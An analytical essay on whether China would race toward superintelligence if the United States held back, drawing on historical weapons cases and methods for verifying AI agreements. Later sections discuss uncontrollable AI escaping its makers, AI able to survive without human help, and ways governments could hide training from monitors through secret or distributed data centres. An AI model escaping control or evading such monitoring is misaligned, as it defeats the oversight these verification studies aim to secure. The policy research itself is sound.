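The best evidence for the argument is China's reaction to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the release caused two kinds of anxiety in China, one about losing ground to America and the other about ideology and regime security. China therefore regulated generative AI while trying to get better at it. DeepSeek's success then alarmed Americans and intensified the contest, as happens in a security dilemma.

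Some Chinese scholars reacted much as we would expect if the argument were right. In *A Reshaped World?*, written after ChatGPT appeared, scholars at Huaqiao University argued that leadership in AI would help determine how power is distributed among countries, through technical standards, productivity and control of information. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能, and in May the city of Beijing announced measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". The industry ministry was more modest, including AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each.

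Fear of the United States explains China's AI regulations less well. A 2023 Foreign Policy article predicted that Xi would have to choose between keeping up in AI and avoiding unrest at home. Baidu, a search company, demonstrated a rival to ChatGPT in March 2023 but could not open it to the public for months, until regulators had finished their rules and granted a licence. The government held back China's most prominent competitor even though the country was behind. Some of these controls also predated the American advance, since China's rules on AI-generated images, sound and text are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

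But Baidu could keep training better models while it waited for a license to release them to the public. The delay shows that the Party put domestic control ahead of a quick release, but not that it was content to stay behind. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 China's policy has swung between control and growth as its view of its technological position and its economy has changed. On this account, both American progress and a weak economy affect Chinese policy.

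### What fear predicts that other motives do not

Several motives could produce most of what China has done.

| Motive | What it would lead us to expect | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of American dominance | Secret state projects, pooled chips, and faster work after American advances even where there is nothing to sell | A huge effort on chips and tighter control of AI technology, but no publicly known crash programme |
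| Economic growth | Money and targets for adoption | The AI+ plan |
| Prestige | Strong models published for the world to use | Free releases by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu |
| Profit | Companies that copy whatever sells, and stop giving models away when that pays better | Some labs have begun to keep models closed |
| Domestic control | Licences before public release, even at the cost of delay | Baidu's wait in 2023 |

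If China speeds up after an American advance, that is weak evidence of fear, because a company afraid of losing customers would do the same. Stronger evidence would be Beijing making sacrifices that growth and profit couldn't justify, such as taking chips from profitable companies or funding a powerful system that nobody was allowed to sell. The best test would be whether China eased off after the United States visibly stopped, but this can't be checked yet because the United States has not stopped.

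China might be able to keep an AI project secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk points out that China has hidden whole cities of defence factories, and thinks an AI model would be easier to hide than a mine, since outsiders don't know how much computing power China has. But it would be hard to staff a secret lab without anyone noticing, because China's star researchers are few and know one another. If well-known researchers suddenly disappeared from public work, that would be strong evidence of a secret project.

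### A Chinese model as strong as Mythos

Beijing may soon have to reveal more about its motives. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the US government has limited who may use it. In June 2026, Tang predicted that China would have an equally strong model by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's staff considered three things Beijing might do with such a model, and four staff members gave odds.

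| What Beijing does | Odds from four staff members | Motive it would fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the company release it freely | 20% to 45% | Growth and prestige |
| Gives ministries and important companies access first | 25% to 65% | Fear of cyberattacks |
| Keeps the full model inside the lab and the government | 10% to 45% | Military advantage or domestic control |

Staged access has the highest average, at 45%. Zhang thinks secrecy is most likely, and adds that outsiders would not find out if she were right.

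The clearest sign of fear so far came in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings in which the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. At about the same time, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best models. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, wants China to build its own Mythos. That sounds like a call to race, but his company sells security to the Chinese government, so he may have a commercial motive.

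These measures would protect what China has without speeding up its AI development. Beijing also hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best models abroad. In July, ChinaTalk noted that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both come out without visible scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biology abilities. In May, a panel of Chinese legal experts had proposed that the most sensitive models never be released abroad or, in some cases, to the public at all.

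The rules Beijing proposed in October are milder. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), they would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and other online services. Days after the proposal, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

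If the government mainly worried about foreign hackers, it would want to limit online use too, although a company can at least monitor what its online customers do. The draft fits better with a wish to keep valuable technology under Chinese control while Chinese companies keep winning customers. A government with that wish may have some fear of the United States, but hardly an overriding one.

DeepSeek could provide a sharper test. Liang told investors that the company would publish even its strongest model. If Beijing forbids that, it will give up prestige and some influence over the world's software developers for security. But the ban alone would not prove that Beijing feared America, since the Party would also want to keep a tool like Mythos from separatists and banned religious groups. The state's next steps would be better evidence. In ChinaTalk's story about a locked-down model, the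 government helps persuade other labs to hand over their computing power to Zhipu, which then builds new cyberweapons. If that happened, it would be hard to deny that China was racing. If officials instead held the model back for months to test whether people could control it, fear of catastrophe would have changed what China does.

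## Testing the argument on past weapons programmes

Nobody can yet observe how Beijing would respond if the United States held back on AI, but two earlier episodes offer some evidence of how a suspicious rival reacts to American restraint. In 1949, American scientists urged their government not to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1969, the United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept them. China's nuclear build-up and a 1972 treaty on missile defences are two further cases that turned out differently.

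| Case | What leaders feared | What they knew of the rival | What they did | Would the rival's restraint have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | American nuclear power | A spy had worked close to the American research | Built it | Probably not under Stalin |
| Soviet biological weapons | Falling behind American science | Only a few intelligence chiefs probably knew that America had stopped | Expanded them in secret | No, because America did stop |
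| Chinese nuclear forces | Attack or coercion by a superpower | America had far more warheads | Kept a small arsenal, then tripled it | Disputed |
| Missile defences | A rival that could strike without suffering retaliation | Satellites could see the other side's sites | Both held back | Yes, because each held back on condition that the other did |

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful. No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, endorsed the idea. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build one, because it "might become a weapon of genocide".

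The other two who signed, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a rival's test, even without inspectors. Cheating without a test would have been hard, because the committee saw no other way to be confident that a design worked. And if the Soviet Union cheated, America could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

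Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, later judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But President Truman had rejected it in January 1950, and America tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and what the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* calls its "first full-fledged H-bomb" in 1955.

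The Soviet programme began before Truman's decision. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov began studying the hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Moscow also had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb project. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that declassified Soviet documents show that Fuchs was closely connected with the hydrogen bomb. So Stalin would have known that the Americans were interested in the weapon, whatever they promised in public.

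Sakharov became one of the bomb's main designers and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. In his memoirs he considered what would have happened if America had held back. He thought nothing would have stopped Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the project. In his view, they would have seen an American halt either as a trick they had to avoid falling for, or as a sign of stupidity or weakness they could exploit.

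It matters a good deal whether Stalin would have seen restraint as a trick or as weakness. Better evidence of restraint might change the mind of a leader who suspects a trick, but not of one who sees weakness and wants to exploit it. Sakharov did not say which view Stalin would have taken, and he didn't need to for his purpose.

His judgement is credible because he spent much of his later life arguing for disarmament and had little reason to excuse Truman. But he was in his twenties in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's deliberations. He was also judging a unilateral American halt, whereas Fermi and Rabi had proposed a joint pledge, which Washington never put to Moscow. Stalin died in March 1953, before either Soviet test, so even if he had ignored such a pledge, it might still have interested his successors.

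Stalin might also have doubted that America was holding back at all. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee recommended more plants to make material for atomic bombs and faster work on battlefield atomic weapons. A Chinese leader could similarly doubt an American pause on superintelligence if the Pentagon kept buying every other kind of military AI.

This case supports the claim that a government afraid of American power may build a terrible weapon whatever America does. But it has little to do with premise 1, because there is little sign that Stalin feared the hydrogen bomb itself.

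### Soviet biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. It disposed of its stocks over the next three years, with American and foreign reporters watching. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons, with on-site inspection and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

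A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It eventually grew to 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. In a crisis, its factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, notes the irony in *Biohazard* that this growth began with Moscow's endorsement of the ban.

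This is the most discouraging of the four cases for anyone who hopes American restraint on AI would lead to Chinese restraint. America stopped first, publicly and without asking for anything in return, and its rival sped up.

Fear of America does not explain very well why the Soviet Union started a new biological weapons programme, because the two men who did most to win approval for it had other reasons to want it. The Soviet General Staff did think the military balance favoured America, and it wanted to match every American advance in technology. The fullest account, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), relies largely on interviews with former weapons scientists because the documents are still secret.

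One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he could catch up only with a great deal of money. He is supposed to have remarked that the Party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new medicines, but would give full support for one weapon. The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of his colleagues thought that biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. Both men could argue that the Americans were about to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. (An American army journal had helpfully published an article in 1970 about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups.)

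The weapons were also badly suited to deterring the United States. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so the likely targets were Europe and China. A programme that Moscow had to hide also could not deter anyone. A government that mainly feared an American biological attack would have wanted Washington to know that it could retaliate in kind.

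Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that America was cheating. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told scientists that the American programme continued, so the Soviet Union needed one too. Some scientists found this crude, but Zilinskas thinks military planners may have believed it. The heads of the KGB and of military intelligence would have seen the raw reports and known that America had stopped, but they may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money from the Politburo.

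American agencies had also encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told Moscow that America was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the agent's messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet expansion.

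Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision, even though the timing suggests it did. He also notes that the deception never comes up in the Central Committee documents he obtained, but those date from 1986 to 1992, so its absence is weak evidence about 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the long history that Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas, differs slightly, saying that the deception may have reinforced a belief Moscow already held.

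Both statements could be true, since a false message can strengthen a belief without changing a decision. Even so, if anyone in Moscow sincerely wondered whether Nixon meant it, his own government had given them new evidence that he did not. Washington would run a similar risk if it announced a pause in AI while some agency or company carried on in secret.

Inspections might have made a difference. If the men who decided sincerely thought that America was cheating, inspectors could have shown them otherwise, and if they knew it was not, inspections would have made their own cheating much harder. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the decision. But a leadership bent on expansion seems unlikely to have signed a treaty with serious inspections, and in the 1990s Russia refused to open its military laboratories even after promising to.

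A change of leader did not end the programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed, and his own generals lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin then promised to abolish it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. So even a Chinese leader who came to want restraint might struggle to impose it on the people building AI systems.

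### China's nuclear forces

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and feared attack by both superpowers, but 55 years later it still had only about 200 warheads. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Mao Zedong settled for a small arsenal because he could not afford a large one. Mao saw no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". As a result, China's leaders were seriously unsure whether any of their missiles would survive a first strike. On his account, China's small arsenal does not show that a frightened government can be content with a modest deterrent.

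Poverty doesn't fully explain China's past weapons decisions. Under Deng Xiaoping, China cancelled two types of battlefield warhead and decided not to deploy a neutron bomb that its scientists had developed. Deng wanted to spend the money on the economy, and officials thought that weapons so easy to use did not suit a strategy of deterrence. This looks like real restraint, although China had decided it did not need the weapons it gave up.

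The arsenal has since tripled. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. China has also been building some 350 new missile silos, most of them in three fields in the northern desert. The estimate assumes that many of the warheads are meant for these silos, because the missiles that Kristensen and colleagues can observe do not account for all 620. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it also reported that production had slowed by 2024.

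Experts disagree about whether fear of America caused the growth. Accurate conventional weapons might help America carry out a first strike, and better missile defences could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived it. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese debates and found that nuclear and conventional forces had become entangled in a security dilemma. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks American decisions, such as the Trump administration's planned missile shield, are the key driver of China's nuclear posture. In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020), Zhao himself warned that China would probably modernise faster if Washington ignored Chinese worries about missile defence.

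Zhao had changed his emphasis by the time of *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), which offers four reasons to doubt that American weapons were the main cause:

- China did not greatly expand its forces after Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Later American improvements were gradual.
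- Silos are a poor answer to missile defences. Missiles that manoeuvre or carry decoys would get past them more cheaply.
- China's own nuclear experts, including leading military ones, had been arguing that the deterrent was largely credible, and the build-up seems to have surprised them.
- Beijing could have blamed American missile defences and put pressure on Washington. Instead it first kept quiet and then denied that it was expanding much at all.

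The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if poverty kept China's arsenal small under Mao, it could also explain why China didn't respond in 1983, and perhaps even in 2002. The second reason counts against missile defence as the motive but not against fear of a first strike, because, as Zhao acknowledges, building many silos gives an attacker far more targets to destroy. Kristensen and colleagues note that the new silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The last two reasons are more persuasive, since a purely technical response to American weapons should not have baffled China's own specialists.

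Zhao's explanation for China's nuclear buildup is political, and involves both insecurity and ambition. Xi Jinping expected relations with America to get worse and ordered more nuclear weapons. As relations did get worse, he came to see America as a threat to the regime's existence. In Zhao's view, Xi believes that America pushes China around because it considers China weak, and that a stronger arsenal will make Washington accept peaceful coexistence. This belief rests more on Xi's intuition than on analysis, and few people in China are in a position to question it.

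If Zhao is right, American restraint on one weapon would not have changed much, because Xi wanted to look strong and fewer American interceptors would not have made China look stronger. The same desire could make Beijing want impressive AI systems even if America had paused. But if Chinese leaders fear what Washington intends for the Communist Party, political reassurance might ease that fear in a way it would not ease a fear of interceptors.

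It is also unclear whether to call this a race. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China will reach parity with America. The Pentagon has projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure that recent reports omit, but even that would be less than half the American stockpile. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, is more pessimistic and quotes an American commander who said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Older estimates, however, were too high. In 1984 American military intelligence thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon reported that year.

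Chinese officials who negotiate with foreigners may not know what their own military is doing. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, told an international conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Zhao, Fu apparently did not know that China was pursuing that capability. A Chinese diplomat could likewise be sincere but badly informed about a secret AI project.

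### The treaty on missile defences

In May 1972, about six weeks after they signed the ban on biological weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each agreed to leave most of its territory undefended against the other's missiles. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. A country with a good missile defence might be tempted to strike first, because it could hope to shoot down whatever missiles its rival had left to fire back, and a rival that feared this would build more missiles.

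The Soviet Union had not always wanted to limit missile defences. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defences saved lives and that offensive weapons were the problem. But America then began to build its own system, and Soviet leaders had good reason to worry that American technology would be better. Because they expected to lose a race in missile defence, they now had a strong interest in preventing one. China might want an AI agreement for the same reason, although a country that hopes to catch up could also use the time an agreement gives it to do so.

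Each side used its own satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked fairly well because missile defences need enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the rules, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. By contrast, Western governments knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme until one of its laboratory directors defected in 1989.

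These two agreements are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. The same Soviet leaders signed both in the same spring, with the same rival, but they broke one from the start and mostly kept the other. One obvious difference between the agreements is whether the rival could see them cheat.

The biological weapons and missile defence cases also differed in whether American restraint depended on Soviet restraint. America had already given up biological weapons unconditionally, so the Soviet Union did not have to give up anything in return. On missile defence, each side held back on condition that the other did, so a Soviet leader who wanted to cheat had to consider that America might build a nationwide shield in reply. Both sides also suspected that the defences of the time would not work very well against a large attack, which made them easier to give up than a weapon that might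 win a war.

Leonid Brezhnev, who signed the treaty, was by one account terrified of nuclear war. Zilinskas quotes Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer of the General Staff, who recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. But Brezhnev disliked thinking about the subject so much that he left it to the defence ministry, which built as many weapons as it could. Both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

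Brezhnev's fear of nuclear war was real and visible, and under him the Soviet Union showed restraint on one weapon while racing in others. If Xi fears AI as much as Brezhnev feared nuclear war, it will matter whether he takes charge of AI policy or avoids the subject.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The withdrawal is a good example of Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors.

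### How far the cases carry over

A government that built hydrogen bombs could keep control of them. It faced some risk of accidents, but the main danger came from the enemy's bombs, which its own were supposed to deter. A leader could therefore dread nuclear war and still think that building more weapons made the country safer. But superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy the winner of the race along with the loser, so a government that raced to build it would add to the danger it feared.

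For this reason, a leadership that feared loss of control would probably race less readily than the nuclear cases suggest. Those cases fit better if Chinese leaders think only American AI is likely to escape control.

Biological weapons come closest to AI in this respect, because germs do escape. In 1937 a scientist at the Soviet programme's main institute accidentally infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow to report on his work. He infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin decided that the institute was endangering the capital and moved it to an island in a lake. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the programme continued for more than a decade. The first accident made the Soviet authorities more careful about where they worked, but they did not stop after either one. However, neither accident threatened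 the state's survival, and an island offers less protection against an AI that can copy itself.

Coming second in AI might also be much worse than coming second in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb three years after America did and suffered no great harm in the meantime. China managed for decades with a small fraction of either superpower's warheads, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, the country that came second might have no equivalent of a small nuclear deterrent, and the pressure to race would be stronger than in any of the four cases. But if nuclear weapons still deterred a country with superintelligence, as Fearon expects, China already has such a deterrent and could wait.

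AI also has many uses besides war. The General Advisory Committee could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known non-military uses, so forgoing it would not have hurt the economy. A government that restrained AI might have to give up growth, medicines and the profits of its largest companies. Ovchinnikov had to present biology as a weapon to get it funded, whereas Chinese AI companies can raise billions by selling something people want.

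In two of the four cases, both Soviet, the rival's restraint did not lead the Soviets to hold back, or probably would not have. This count does not give a 50% chance that China would race against an America that had stopped. The cases were picked because they are instructive, and they are not independent, since the same few men in Moscow took part in two of them. A different selection would give a different count. Sweden and South Korea, for example, both started work towards nuclear weapons and gave it up, but each could hope for American protection, which nobody is offering China.

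## Finding out whether the other side is holding back

The Soviet Union mostly kept the treaty on missile defences, which American satellites could check, but broke the ban on biological weapons, which satellites could not check. Restraint on AI would similarly depend on how well Beijing and Washington could monitor each other.

Jervis thought the severity of a security dilemma depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether preparations for the two look different. If defence is easier, a country can make itself safe without leaving its neighbour exposed. If the preparations look different, a country that only wants safety can show this by building fortresses instead of tanks. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the preparations look alike, because a peaceful country then has to arm like an aggressor.

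AI does badly on appearances. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's. A government that built superintelligence only to escape American domination would build much the same thing as one that wanted to dominate America. Whether attack is easier depends mainly on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which Fearon doubts. (*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states fare worst when attack has a middling advantage, but agrees that they do best when defence is much easier.)

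Mutual restraint avoids part of this problem. Beijing might never be able to tell whether an American superintelligence project was defensive or aggressive, but if neither country were allowed one, Beijing would only have to find out whether America had such a project.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

The obvious way to find out is for each side to let the other inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to this because often no level of inspection meets two requirements. An inspection has to reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting country could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race.

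In their model, one country can arm in secret and the other monitors it. The monitoring country offers better terms in their disputes as a reward for not arming, and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. The deal holds if the expected loss from discovery outweighs the expected gain from cheating, so a country that could arm quickly, or gain a great deal by arming, needs closer monitoring. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible, even for a weapon that gave a decisive advantage. So the size of the advantage AI might give doesn't by itself rule out an agreement, but the risk of inspectors learning other secrets could.

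Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. A Chinese leadership worried about the Party's hold on power might likewise keep Americans out of its data centres even if it had nothing to hide there, so a refusal would be weak evidence of racing. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst in states that control the press and run the relevant sites themselves. China controls the press, but private companies run many of its data centres.

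Governments also have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than expert estimates. Inspections were needed for underground tests, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left those tests out.

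Daley worries that better technology could make this bargaining harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal, from the same records, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected country would then hand over less data, and opponents of the agreement would use the resulting doubt to demand more access. Daley wants checks that separate the finding on compliance from everything else in the records and let the inspected country see what the inspectors kept. Nobody has shown that such checks would work against a hostile government.

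*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rivals could develop the tools for checking compliance together, partly because each would more easily trust a tool it had helped make. It points to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might plant a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance, so the paper proposes publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

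### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would have to examine them closely. But AI also runs through the economy and the armed forces, so these inspections would expose a great deal about both. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

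Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests and agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But they think superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable chips, and because no economy depends on superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Governments could also keep their largest training sites apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see less of the military systems.

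Giving up a future system would probably expose fewer secrets than giving up one already in use. It is less clear that a superintelligence project would stand out, because outsiders can see how large a data centre is but not what its owners hope to build. The largest data centres mostly serve companies with commercial products. The sequence that Liang Wenfeng described to DeepSeek's investors, from reasoning to agents to a model that develops its own successor, has no obvious point at which a product becomes a superintelligence project.

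An agreement could avoid this problem by banning every training run above a certain size, so that inspectors would not have to judge intentions. But both countries would then have to give up large commercial models too. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

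The disagreement is partly about how AI will develop. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to spread like electricity, without giving anyone a long lead, whereas Katzke and Futerman consider a sudden leap by a single project. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through digital watermarks or special hardware. That might calm an ordinary arms race, but it would do little to prevent loss of control, because a civilian superintelligence could escape as easily as a military one.

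### What satellites and sales records can show

Training the most capable models still takes large buildings full of scarce chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These buildings can be identified by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. High power use could also reveal a data centre, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a government might be able to generate the power secretly.

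Epoch AI, a research group, has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should be able to locate more. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), so those 1.12 million could fill eleven clusters of 100,000 if the chips were good enough.

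New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But China is trying to build its own supply chain, and counting the output of Chinese factories would require Beijing's consent. Smuggled chips leave few records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that border guards cannot find chips with radiation detectors, as they can nuclear material.

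Engineers are also working on chips that help to prove where they are. A chip answers a message from a trusted server, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in its reply shows the maximum distance between them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this as a new method that, unlike the established one of on-site inspection, is not invasive. It suggests that enforcing American export controls could serve as a trial run for a later treaty. Chinese officials who want chips that foreigners can't interfere with may not see enforcement that way.

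### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk points out that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of this. A satellite image of a data centre does not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are being used. Estimates of what Chinese companies have bought or made can't show this either, since the chips may be idle or belong to someone else by now.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on China to declare its chips, because inspectors can tell whether a declaration is complete only if they know roughly what the total should be. If China declared two million chips and outsiders could estimate the true number only to within 10%, the margin of error would be 200,000 chips, enough for two very large secret clusters. America has more chips, so the same percentage error in China's estimate of the American total could hide even more of them.

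Inspectors would not have to find every missing chip if they could show that no large group of missing chips was working together. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that well-hidden sites, such as underwater data centres, would be hard to find with inspections and satellite images, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

### Research that needs few chips

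A country could also obey a limit on chips while developing algorithms that need fewer of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an investigation which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a country that wanted to be sure its ideas worked would have to test them on more chips, which others might notice.

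Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s to train today. At the slower rate, 10,000 would be enough in just over two years, and at the faster rate in about seven months. A project of that size would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A treaty that limited chips but left research alone might therefore not last long.

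Checking on research mostly means checking on people. Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Governments could also reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. Insiders have exposed secret programmes before: the United States learned of much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. But the method depends on luck, and it will work less well if AI takes over the research. A government can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, and the copies have no families to take abroad. (Scher notes one advantage, which is that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.)

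Secret state projects are the hardest to check for, because governments may refuse to open military data centres whether or not they are cheating. Members of the treaty banning chemical weapons have the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

### Losing the option to stop

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

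| How hard to reverse | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US–China war |
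| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitors on chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; lack of enforcement |

Training a catastrophically dangerous model is in the top row even if nobody releases it, because its developer could not prove it had deleted every copy. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many machines. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so governments would have to watch any small cluster that could run the model, instead of a limited number of large data centres.

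Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a harmful one. Models may be close to meeting that definition, since METR thinks help from AI explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

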